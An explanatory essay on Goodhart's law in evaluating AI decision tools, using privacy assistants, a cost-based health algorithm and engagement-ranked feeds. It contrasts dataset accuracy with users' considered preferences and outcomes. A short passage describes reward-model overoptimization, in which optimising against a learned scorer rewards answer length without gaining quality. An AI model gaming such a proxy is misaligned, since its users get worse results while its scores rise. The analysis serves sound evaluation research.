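# Goodhart's law in validating AI decision tools: dataset accuracy and what users want

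## Two meanings of validation, and what Goodhart's law adds

AI decision tools recommend a choice to a person or make it for them. Developers often check such a tool by reporting how often its answers match those in a dataset. Goodhart's law is the observation that once people or algorithms aim at a measure, it tends to stop tracking the goal it used to track. The law is relevant here because developers build and choose tools to raise the match rate, which is only a stand-in for how well a tool helps its user.

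One example is a privacy assistant, software that predicts a person's privacy decisions, such as whether to let an app read their location, and recommends or applies them. According to *SoK*, a survey of such assistants (Morel, Iwaya and Fischer-Hübner, 2025), they are in demand because apps, websites and household devices ask for so many privacy decisions that people tire and decide badly. Suppose a weather app asks for the user's location. The assistant uses facts such as the type of data, the time of day and the user's earlier choices to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely the user is to allow the request. It recommends "allow" above some cut-off, say 0.5, and "deny" below it.

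### Scoring a tool on stored decisions

Developers collect past decisions to build the assistant. Each example pairs a description of a request with a label, the answer recorded in the dataset as the right one. Here the label is the "allow" or "deny" that the user chose.

The developers then divide the examples into training, validation and test data. A learning algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit the training data. The developers use the validation data to compare versions of the model and to choose settings that the algorithm doesn't, such as the model's size or when to stop training. They hold back the test data for an independent check at the end. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines all three kinds of data in much this way. The division guards against overfitting, in which a model reproduces the examples it trained on but does badly on new ones.

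Accuracy is the share of examples on which the prediction equals the label. An assistant that matches 870 of 1,000 test decisions has an accuracy of 87%. If the users allowed the request in 800 of those decisions, a program that always answers "allow" would score 80%, only seven points lower.

Accuracy also depends on the cut-off, but a second common score, AUC, does not. AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve is the ROC curve, which shows how many allowed requests a tool gets right, and how many denied requests it wrongly lets through, as the cut-off moves. The AUC is the chance that the tool gives a higher number to a randomly chosen request that the user allowed than to a randomly chosen request that the user denied. A tool that guesses gets 0.5, and a tool that ranks every allowed request above every denied one gets 1.

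An example with four requests shows the difference between AUC and accuracy. The tool gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two requests that the user allowed, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that the user denied. There are four ways to pair an allowed request with a denied one, and the tool scores the allowed request higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.5, accuracy is 50%, because the tool wrongly denies the request at 0.4 and wrongly allows the one at 0.6. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 raises accuracy to 75% but does not change the AUC.

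### Validation in engineering

In machine learning, unlike in engineering, "validation" means measuring a model's performance on data it did not train on. Strictly, it refers to the stage between training and the final test, when developers compare versions of the model, but writers also use it for that test.

In its systems engineering guidance, NASA separates verification from validation. Engineers verify a product by showing that it complies with every "shall" statement in the written requirements. They validate it by showing that it achieves its intended purpose in its intended environment, under realistic or simulated conditions and for typical users. NASA tells them to keep asking, "Are we building the right product for our users and other stakeholders?"

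In this vocabulary, a test-set score looks more like verification. If the specification requires the assistant to match at least 85% of stored decisions, an accuracy of 87% verifies that it does. Nobody has yet checked whether people who install the assistant end up with the settings they want, which is a separate question.

Official texts on AI use both senses. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the engineering sense in its AI Risk Management Framework, where validation means objective evidence that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. The AI Act uses "validation data" as machine-learning researchers do, but it defines the "performance" of an AI system as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is close to what NASA means by validation. The vocabulary is still unsettled. When NIST published a draft guide to testing AI, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for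 Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026), it first asked readers to comment on the definitions of testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

Morel and colleagues follow a scheme in which "evaluation" means trying a tool in real practice with real users, and "validation" means a limited study under laboratory conditions. This nearly reverses NASA's usage. Readers can therefore learn very little from the sentence "we validated the assistant" until they know whether any users took part. The unambiguous name for the machine-learning practice is dataset validation, which means measuring a tool's performance on stored examples with recorded answers, without users. Researchers also call this offline evaluation, as opposed to online evaluation, in which they observe real users of a running system.

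### What it means to meet a user's needs

Validation in the engineering sense requires an account of users' needs. The standard reference is part 11 of the ISO 9241 series, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2023. It defines usability as the extent to which particular users can use a system to "achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction" in a particular context of use. The context covers the users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their surroundings.

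Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which users achieve their goals. Accuracy here means the user's success with the tool, which is not directly related to the share of labels that a model matches. Efficiency is the time, effort, money and materials used relative to the results. An assistant that gives excellent advice but asks fifty questions first may be inefficient. Satisfaction is how far the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses to using the tool meet their needs and expectations.

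ISO treats usability as an outcome of use rather than an attribute of the product, though a product's attributes can contribute to it. On that definition, a score computed on a dataset can at most predict a tool's usability, because nobody in the dataset is using the tool.

"What the user wants" can mean three different things. A user might install a torch app and tap "allow" when it asks for location, mainly to dismiss the dialogue box. The dataset then holds the label "allow". The user's considered preference is what they would choose when informed and given time to reflect, which could well be "deny" if the app's maker sells location data. Their satisfaction is how their experience of the assistant compares with their needs and expectations, which researchers usually learn by asking. The user outcome is what happens to them as a result of using the assistant, even if they don't notice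 it. In this example, it includes whether a data broker obtains a record of their movements.

An assistant that learns to allow such requests could score well and please this user, who sees fewer interruptions, while acting against their considered preference and leaving them worse off. Experiments suggest that people can be more satisfied with a system that helps them less. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people rated one of two decision-support systems as more helpful and trusted it more, but performed significantly better with the other.

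### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 discussion of UK monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." As Thomas and Uminsky (2020) recount in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, central banks had tried in the early 1970s to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had moved steadily with it. In most cases the relationship broke down once the measure became the target.

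The familiar wording came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote about audit in British universities in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The psychologist Donald Campbell had independently made a parallel claim: the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt both the indicator and the process it monitors. According to Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Campbell made the claim first.

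Goodhart's sentence concerns a statistical relationship that someone tries to use for control, while Strathern's covers any target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) tried to make the idea more exact. They define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal, to collapse. They distinguish four ways this can happen, and the examples below apply each to the privacy assistant.

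| Variant | What happens | Example with a dataset score |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. | A team tests forty versions and ships the top scorer, whose lead comes partly from lucky matches with this particular test set. |
| Extremal | Optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. | Between 70% and 85% accuracy, higher-scoring versions give better advice. A version reaches 97% by reproducing users' slips and hurried taps. |
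| Causal | Someone intervenes in a way that moves the proxy and leaves the goal where it was. | Developers delete the ambiguous requests from the dataset. Accuracy rises, and the assistant is the same as before. |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the proxy. | A vendor knows that buyers compare scores on a public dataset, so it trains its assistant on the test answers. |

The causal variant can also arise even if nobody alters the data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example involving a reward model, a program that scores another program's answers in place of human judges. Suppose longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are both long and good. A reward model may then learn to use length as a sign of quality, and choosing answers with high scores yields longer answers that are no better.

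Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional variant unavoidable because, with any inexact measure, the highest scorers will on average be less good than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which illustrates it with a team that drafts basketball players on height alone, presents it as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, since developers who know roughly how noisy a score is can discount a high one. Both points hold, and how serious the problem is depends on what developers hope to do about it. Discounting corrects what they expect from the winner, but it cannot identify which of the forty versions was really the best. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that how bad the problem gets under heavy selection depends on how often very large discrepancies between proxy and goal occur.

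There is also a dispute about whether this variant should be called Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* raises the objection that the variant does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that any definition wide enough to include it becomes very broad. The objection has force, because the errors in the proxy were there before anyone selected on it. But selection makes those errors favour the winner, which is enough to call this an effect of optimisation, though it is the variant closest to an ordinary measurement problem.

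### A poor proxy and a proxy that optimisation has spoiled

A validity gap is a difference between a proxy and its goal that exists before anyone optimises the proxy. Strictly, Goodhart's law is about how optimising the proxy then affects its link to the goal. Strathern's wording implies this, since a measure can only stop being good if it was good to begin with.

Suppose a dataset uses 1,000 stored decisions as labels. Of these, 880 are sound, meaning they agree with the user's considered preference, and 120 are unsound because the user was hurried or misinformed. An early version of the assistant matches 750 of the sound labels and 70 of the unsound ones, for an accuracy of 82%. Because an unsound label records the wrong choice, the assistant gives the right advice in the 50 cases where it misses one. It therefore serves the considered preference in 750 + 50 cases, or 80%. The two-point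 difference is a validity gap.

Now the developers tune the assistant for accuracy. The new version matches 770 of the sound labels and 110 of the unsound ones, because hurried taps follow patterns that a model can learn. This raises accuracy by six percentage points to 88%, but the assistant now serves the considered preference in only 770 + 10 cases, or 78%, which is two points lower than before. This is the Goodhart effect. Testing on held-out data would not reveal it, because the test labels came from the same hurried users as the training labels.

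| | Accuracy on labels | Agreement with considered preference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 82% | 80% | 2 points |
| Tuned version | 88% | 78% | 10 points |

Optimisation does not always have this result. If the tuning had taught the assistant mostly sound decisions, both columns would have gone up, and the developers would have been right to tune it.

Writers often confuse the two problems. For example, Thomas and Uminsky's discussion of Goodhart's law includes a study in which researchers searched medical records for predictors of stroke. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the strongest. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, had the tests and received the billing code, rather than who had suffered a stroke, so the model had largely picked out people who use a lot of health care. This is a validity gap, because the billing code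 would have been a faulty record of strokes even if nobody had ever trained a model on it.

Thomas and Uminsky, however, give a good reason why such a gap seldom stays harmless in machine learning. Training adjusts a model to reduce a numerical loss, so the measure is the target by definition. Even a team's first published score comes after a good deal of optimisation. A proxy that no one has optimised is therefore hard to find, but researchers can compare how closely a proxy tracks the goal under weaker and stronger optimisation.

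Morel and colleagues distinguish the two concerns in a sentence about assistants tested only on datasets. They write that such a test may fail to capture users' expectations and may also be subject to Goodhart's law. Schuff and colleagues distinguish them in their data on programs that answer questions and explain the answers. They report that the usual automatic scores correlate poorly with people's ratings of the explanations, which is a validity gap. They also report that the scores become less informative the more often researchers use them, which they attribute to Goodhart's law.

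A single comparison of scores with users' preferences, satisfaction or outcomes is enough to show a validity gap. Showing a Goodhart effect requires at least two such comparisons, at different degrees of optimisation, and the link must be weaker at the higher degree. A low correlation between accuracy and user ratings, measured only once, could mean that the proxy was poor from the start.

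## How AI privacy assistants have been tested

Designers of privacy assistants seldom compare a system's score with users' responses even once. Morel and colleagues searched four databases in October 2023, screened 1,697 papers and followed up the citations of the relevant ones. They selected 39 papers, each proposing an assistant. In 16 of these, the designers assessed the system with a user study. In nine more, people only supplied data, such as the decisions the system would learn to predict. The remaining 14 involved no users.

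The user studies ranged from satisfaction questionnaires to randomised experiments. Morel and colleagues graded them with a checklist from the Center for Evidence-Based Management, rating 12 of the 16 low or very low and only two high. *AI-Driven Personalized Privacy Assistants* (Morel, Iwaya and Fischer-Hübner, 2025) updated the review to February 2025, covering 41 papers and 15 user studies. Nine of those studies were rated low or very low, and the same two were rated high.

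These grades are less harsh than they sound, because the checklist rates how well a study supports a claim about cause and effect. Ten of the twelve low-rated studies were cross-sectional, meaning they questioned or observed people at a single point in time. Such a study can record well whether people liked an assistant, but it is much weaker evidence that the assistant changed anything for them.

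### Scores in different units

Morel and colleagues contrast user studies with "purely statistical" validation, meaning validation on a dataset. Researchers often do this by cross-validation, in which they split the data into parts, train on all but one, test on the part they left out, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Morel and colleagues accept that dataset validation may be more statistically rigorous, but object that it is "far from being able to reflect reality".

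The scores from different papers are not comparable either, because they measure different things. In one column, the review lists an accuracy of 95% for two systems, but Wijesekera and colleagues' figure is for predicting users' permission decisions, while Tan and colleagues' is for detecting privacy leaks. The same column also contains an AUC of 86.8%, a satisfaction rate of up to 72.2% and an acceptability rating of 3.78 out of 5. Another team counted how often its system identified the right category of data.

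Morel and colleagues warn about Goodhart's law in half a sentence, and they report no assistant whose score rose while its users got less from it. Most of the papers they collected could not have shown such a case, because the designers did not test the assistant with users. The review therefore shows a gap in testing, but not whether a Goodhart effect has occurred.

Teams that test AI privacy assistants measure different things, so they cannot easily optimise for the same score. This gives some reason to expect a weaker Goodhart effect here than in fields where everyone competes on one dataset, although each team still trains its model towards its own score. Morel and colleagues recommend that designers validate usability with a high-quality user study that also covers the accuracy of the decisions. They also want standard evaluations so that people can compare assistants. That would be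 useful, but a standard dataset score would also give developers a shared target.

### The Carnegie Mellon field study

One of the two highly rated studies is *Follow My Recommendations* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016), from Carnegie Mellon University. It tested an assistant with 72 people on their own Android phones. Participants adopted 78.7% of its recommendations and later changed 5.1% of the settings they had adopted.

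Reports of this study differ on the number of participants. Schaffhauser (2016), in *Assistance, Please! Smartphone Users Prefer Help with Privacy Settings*, reports 84. In an earlier draft, *To Deny, or Not to Deny* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016), 84 is the number of people whose settings trained the assistant, and a different 51 people took part in the test. The university's press release, *It’s Automatic* (Spice, 2016), reports 49 people with the assistant and 23 without, which matches the published total of 72.

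| | Draft | Published study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with the assistant | 29 | 49 |
| Participants without it | 22 | 23 |
| Recommendations adopted | 73.7% | 78.7% |
| Adopted settings later changed | 5.6% | 5.1% |

Liu and colleagues first collected training data from the 84 people, who used a permission manager for two weeks. Android allowed permissions by default at the time, so an "allow" on someone's phone might only mean that the owner had never checked the setting. To get more deliberate settings, the researchers sent each person a daily "nudge" in the second week. This message showed how often apps had accessed a type of data and, where known, why. The researchers also dropped settings for apps that the person had neither opened nor made an explicit choice about. This left 3,559 settings, 81% of them "allow".

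An algorithm then grouped people with similar settings into seven profiles. One permissive profile contained 67 of the 84 people, and a very restrictive one contained two. In cross-validation, adding the profiles raised the model's F1 score, which penalizes both wrong and missed predictions, from 74% to 90%. Many papers in the review end their evaluation at about this stage.

Liu and colleagues then tested the assistant with new participants. For the first two days, it only recorded what the apps on each phone accessed. On the third day, it asked up to five yes-or-no questions, chosen based on the apps the person had installed. A question might be about location access in general or only for advertising. The assistant used the answers to assign the person a profile, and used the profile to recommend denying certain permissions to certain apps. The person could accept all the recommendations,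 switch individual items back to "allow", or reject everything. From the fourth day, participants received one nudge a day for six days. A control group had the same permission manager and nudges, but no questions or recommendations.

The review lists the 78.7% adoption rate in its accuracy column, but this is the share of proposed denials that people accepted, so it does not count denials that the assistant should have proposed and didn't. The draft reports that participants with the assistant accepted 123 of 167 recommendations, but on the same day they denied another 85 permissions that the assistant had not mentioned. Only 59% of their denials that day therefore came from the assistant. Thirteen of the 29 received no recommendations, either because their answers were permissive or because they had none of the apps that their profile would restrict.

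### Agreement or deference

Adoption is good evidence of agreement if people thought about the recommendations before accepting them. Some clearly did. Of the 16 people in the draft who received recommendations, nine rejected at least one, and seven of those nine said the recommendation would have restricted an app's features. Of the seven who accepted everything, five said the recommendations matched their preferences and five said they trusted the assistant (people could give more than one reason).

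Participants' trust might mean that they had checked the list and found it sensible, or that they hadn't checked it. The design also made it easy to accept the list, because the assistant denied every item on it that the person did not switch back. One participant was pleased that a single click had replaced 10 or 20. Morel and colleagues raise the same concern about assistants in general, asking whether people who follow privacy recommendations show automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice and ignore evidence against it.

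People reversed few of their choices during the following week. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the original choices tended to be correct. It also seems to answer the worry that people had merely deferred, since they could have changed their minds that week. But the nudges told people how often apps were collecting their data, which is a reason to keep a denial in place. Reminding them of the features they had lost would have been a harder test.

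The control group in the draft also weakens this reading. During the nudging phase, people without the assistant reversed 8 denials, compared with 140 they had made over the study, or about 6%. People with the assistant reversed 18, compared with 244, or about 7%. Both groups rarely reversed a denial, whether or not an assistant had proposed it. Ordinary inertia would explain this about as well as good recommendations would. Giving some participants recommendations from the wrong profile would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

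The direct evidence on satisfaction is moderately favourable. In the draft, people who received recommendations gave them a median usefulness rating of 5 out of 7, but at the end they were not significantly more or less comfortable with their settings than the other participants. Spice reports that in the final study people with the assistant were more comfortable than those without, but gives no figures. The final study's larger sample might explain why its result differed from the draft's.

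The participants were also unusual. They all had "rooted" phones, on which the owner has removed the maker's restrictions. Those who supplied the training data were mostly young men with a strong interest in privacy, and the test group was similar. Such people probably examine permissions more closely than most, so deference could be more common among ordinary users.

A prospective user can still learn much more from the study than from the F1 score. People accepted most of the recommendations for the apps on their own phones and rarely regretted it within a week, but the study does not show how many of those settings matched their considered preferences.

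### Assistants based on language models

Older assistants usually learn from the pooled decisions of many users. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) presents this as a limitation, because users have to upload their preferences and past decisions to a central body. A language model can instead start from a few sentences by the user about what they want. Only one of the 41 papers in the updated review used language models, but researchers have since done more work on them and on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

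Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, ran a user study to find out what influences people's decisions about an agent's access to their data. They then trained a model to predict those decisions. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% on its high-confidence predictions. Without a record of the user's earlier permissions, accuracy was 66.9%. Although people took part, this is dataset validation, because their role was to supply the decisions the model had to match. The 94.4% figure also excludes requests where the model's confidence was low, which someone still has to decide.

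Matching "allow" and "deny" decisions covers only part of what people want from such a system. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, reports that users also care whether an agent's action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened.

For *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) asked 307 people in the US and UK to write a short statement of their privacy preferences and then decide on a series of permission requests from well-known apps, which produced 14,682 decisions. The language model GPT-4o decided on the same requests. Its answers matched 66.5% of the participants' answers when it wasn't given their statements and 70.4% when it was.

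These percentages are lower than the older scores in the review, but the datasets differ. In the newer dataset, participants denied 56% of the requests, so a program that always answered "deny" would have matched 56% of the decisions. In the Carnegie Mellon training data, always answering "allow" would have matched 81%. A score of 70.4% on the newer dataset therefore shows more skill than 80% would have on the older one.

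Agreement also varied widely around the average. With the statements, it ranged from 22% for one participant to 100% for another, and for some people the statement lowered agreement, by up to 33 percentage points. Groschupp and colleagues looked at the ten people with the largest drops and found that some had written a strongly permissive statement and then made restrictive decisions, or the reverse.

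Participants then saw up to eight of the model's decisions, with its reasons, and said whether they agreed. Where its decision differed from their earlier one, they now agreed with it 49% of the time, disagreed 42% of the time, and were otherwise unsure. They accepted the model's decision in 60% of cases where they had chosen "allow" and it had chosen "deny", but in only 27% of cases where the reverse was true. If they had simply deferred to the model, these rates would have been about equal. However, they had just read its reasons, and Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how far participants agreed because the model was correct rather than persuasive.

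The requests in this study were hypothetical, so the model's decisions did not affect participants. Participants chose "allow" in the study for only 77% of the 472 permissions they had granted on their own phones. This discrepancy alone makes a perfect match with the recorded answers a doubtful goal.

Groschupp and colleagues tried to allow for users' mistakes by calculating an adjusted success rate, which ranged from 79% to 99% depending on the type of request. They counted every case in which the model agreed with the user as a success, and added the estimated share of disagreements in which the model was right. For requests that the researchers thought an assistant should deny, for example because they had nothing to do with the app's purpose, the model agreed with the user 55.3% of the time and denied the request in 85.4% of the disagreements. This gives an adjusted rate of 55.3% + (0.854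 × 44.7%), or about 93.5%, but the model denied only 86.5% of these requests. The difference of seven percentage points comes from requests that both the user and the model allowed, which the formula counts as successes even though the researchers thought they should be denied.

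## When the recorded answer is not what the user wanted

A dataset score counts matches with labels, so its value to users depends on where the labels came from. The four main sources are what people did, what people say they want, the judgments of hired annotators, and records that an organisation keeps for its own purposes.

### Where labels come from

Past behaviour is usually the easiest source to collect, because apps already log it. A tap or click records what someone did, which can depend on hurry, default settings and the layout of the dialogue box. The Carnegie Mellon researchers sent their daily nudges to get people to choose their settings more deliberately.

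Asking people what they want avoids some of this, but their answers depend on how the question is worded and how much thought they give it. They may also describe the person they would like to be. In the GPT-4o study, some people's statements about privacy contradicted their decisions.

Hired annotators who label examples for someone else have to guess at things only that person knows. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), human readers and GPT-4 both labeled how angry, sad, anxious or happy a tweet's author was. The two sets of labels led to similar findings, which is reassuring. But a reader's politics can affect how much anger they see in a tweet, and GPT-4 had no access to images or linked pages. Agreement between the readers and GPT-4 is also weaker evidence of what the author felt than the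 author's own account would be.

Administrative records, such as bills and diagnoses, document an institution's dealings with a person. The medical study described earlier, for example, used billing codes as a proxy for strokes.

### How the more accurate model can be worse

Suppose a test set for a privacy assistant holds 100 permission requests, each answered "allow" or "deny", and the recorded tap differs from the user's considered preference on 20 of them. A model that fails to match one of those 20 taps gives the answer the user would have preferred.

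Model A matches 95 taps and misses five. If all five misses are among the 80 requests where the tap was right, A gives the considered preference on only 75 requests, because it repeats the unwanted tap on the other 20. If all five are among the 20 unwanted taps, A gives the considered preference on those five and on all 80 of the others, for a total of 85. Any other split gives a total in between.

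Model B gives the considered preference on 90 requests and misses it on ten. If all ten misses are among the 80 requests with sound taps, B matches 70 of those taps and none of the 20 unwanted ones, so its accuracy is 70%. If all ten are among the 20 requests with unwanted taps, B matches all 80 sound taps and ten unwanted ones, so its accuracy is 90%.

| | Recorded taps matched | Considered preferences matched |
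|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 75 to 85 |
| Model B | 70 to 90 | 90 |
| A model that copies every tap | 100 | 80 |
| A model that always gives the considered preference | 80 | 100 |

A developer who selects models by accuracy will always choose A, although B serves the user better on at least five requests in every hundred. A model that never failed the user would score 80%, 15 points below A.

This reversal requires mistaken taps that follow a pattern. Since A misses only five taps, it must reproduce at least 15 of the 20 unwanted ones, and it could hardly do that if they were random slips. With random slips, a model that gives the considered preference on 90% of requests would match about 74% of taps (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%), and one that gives it on 80% would match about 68%. Both scores understate how often the model gives the considered preference, but the better model still scores higher.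 A larger test set reduces the noise that random label errors add to a comparison between models, but it doesn't help with errors that a model can learn.

### Health cost as a label for health need

A well-documented case of patterned label error comes from American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helped choose patients for extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people in the United States each year. Hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of each patient's care.

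Cost seemed a reasonable choice. Sicker patients usually cost more, insurance claims record costs well, and the care programmes were partly meant to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it also measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Black and White patients with the same risk score had similar costs. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Blood pressure, blood sugar and other test results were also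 worse for Black patients.

The reason was that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss possible causes, including barriers to care, discrimination and distrust of the health system. Whatever the causes, an algorithm that predicted cost accurately would underestimate how ill Black patients were.

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. For each one, they looked at the patients it placed in the top 3% for risk.

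| Label | Share of all costs due to the top-risk group | Black patients' share of the top-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group. A buyer who tested the models on cost would have preferred the total-cost model, much as the developer in the worked example prefers Model A. (The paper's abstract gives a larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%. That comes from a separate simulation, in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin.)

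### When impulse supplies the label

Costs differed from needs largely because of how the health system dealt with patients. Behavioural labels can mislead even without outside interference, because people sometimes do things they would rather not do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest actually hopes someone will take the bowl away.

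Relying on "revealed preference" means inferring what people want from what they choose. Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of how this goes wrong on an online platform. Their user looks through a stream of posts or videos and has two sides, one impulsive and one reflective. Each item appeals to the impulsive side with probability *p*, which the paper calls "moreishness", and when it does, the user goes straight on to the next item. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to leave.

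The reflective side gets an average value *v* from each item for as long as it remains interested, and its interest survives each item with probability *q*. Each item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. On average, the reflective side stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items and gains *v* − *W* from each. Impulse then keeps the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, which bring no value and still cost *W* apiece. This gives two formulas:

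- Expected items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- Expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The user's reflective side can foresee all this, so the user doesn't visit if the expected benefit is negative. The table shows the results for *W* = 1 and *v* = 2.

| Content | *p* | *q* | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
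| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |
| Not moreish, but interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |

Two of these rows have sessions of eight items, but one session is worth four times as much to the user as the other. A platform that records only session length cannot tell them apart. If it keeps making its content more moreish, sessions will lengthen steadily until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content with the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit.

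The platform in this model tries to make its users happy but fails because it mistakes what they do for what they want. Removing the advertising motive would therefore not be enough to fix the problem.

Moreish content isn't always bad for people, since what appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection. If *v* in the example rises with moreishness, as 2 + 0.8*p*, the benefit grows from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, and shrinks after that. Longer sessions therefore mean a happier user until *p* reaches 0.5.

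Kleinberg and colleagues show that session length is a good guide if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. The second condition matters even for a user with no impulsive side, who may spend longer on a series of instructional videos than on one short video that would have taught them the same thing. A platform could find out what kind of content it has by asking a sample of users how satisfied they were with a session and comparing their answers with the session's length.

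### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues made this kind of comparison on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. Twitter ranked tweets by each user's predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent on a tweet. The researchers recruited 806 American users, some of whom took part up to four times, and collected 1,730 usable sets of answers.

A browser extension covered each person's screen while it recorded the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to be shown tweets like it. They scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1.

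In the 2023 preprint by Milli, Carroll and colleagues, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (average scores of 0.53 against 0.51). For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower (0.47 against 0.52). These differences are small, but Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, and from that alone one would expect users to have clearly preferred its choices.

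The tweets the algorithm selected also expressed more anger than the latest tweets did, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility between left and right, by 0.24 standard deviations. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading them.

The study is good evidence that engagement and stated preference differ, at least on politics. It is weaker evidence of a Goodhart effect, because Milli and colleagues did not measure how closely engagement tracked stated preference when Twitter optimised less for engagement. Their participants were also younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats.

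### When a tool shapes its own labels

A tool in use affects what people do, and developers often train the next version on the result. For example, a user might get 100 requests, 40 of which they would deny on reflection. Without an assistant, the user notices and denies 30 of those 40 and allows everything else, so a program that always answers "allow" matches 70% of the recorded answers. The developers then install that program as an assistant, with "allow" already selected. The user pays less attention and overrides it only ten times. The program now matches 90% of the recorded answers, although it still agrees with the user's considered preference on 60 requests.

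El-Mhamdi and Hoang criticise tests on fixed datasets for missing such dynamics. In their simplified simulation, recommendations change the user's preferences, and pushing the measure higher can end up harming the goal. A stored dataset cannot show this because it records only how people reacted to what they saw at the time. Developers can reduce the problem by withholding recommendations on a random share of requests and testing only on those, though habits users have already picked up from the tool will carry over.

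A loop of this kind may operate on X. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. They compared each person's stated values, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values that posts expressed. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to fit their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 (on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and −1 a perfect reversal). Among these posts, the ones the algorithm favoured tended slightly the other way, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

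Replies could explain part of this. The posts people liked and reposted fitted their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to had almost no correlation with their values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People often reply to argue. According to code Twitter published in 2023, the ranking algorithm gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post may therefore see more posts like it, argue with those too, and supply more data of the same kind.

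Epstein and colleagues say this mechanism still needs a causal test. The evidence for it is thin, because replies were only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded and the labelled engagement data came from just 149 people. The evidence for a mismatch between the feed and users' values is stronger, since a replication found largely the same pattern, although the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive in the replication.

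### The case for behavioural labels

Economists have often trusted what people do over what they say, because people's answers may not predict their behaviour and may be what they think researchers want to hear. Surveys also depend on participants paying attention. In the Twitter study, participants completed the survey 2,026 times across the four rounds, and the researchers discarded about one in seven of these responses because of failed attention checks. Those who passed still had to answer several questions on each of about twenty tweets, so they probably didn't reflect on each answer as much as the term "considered preference" implies.

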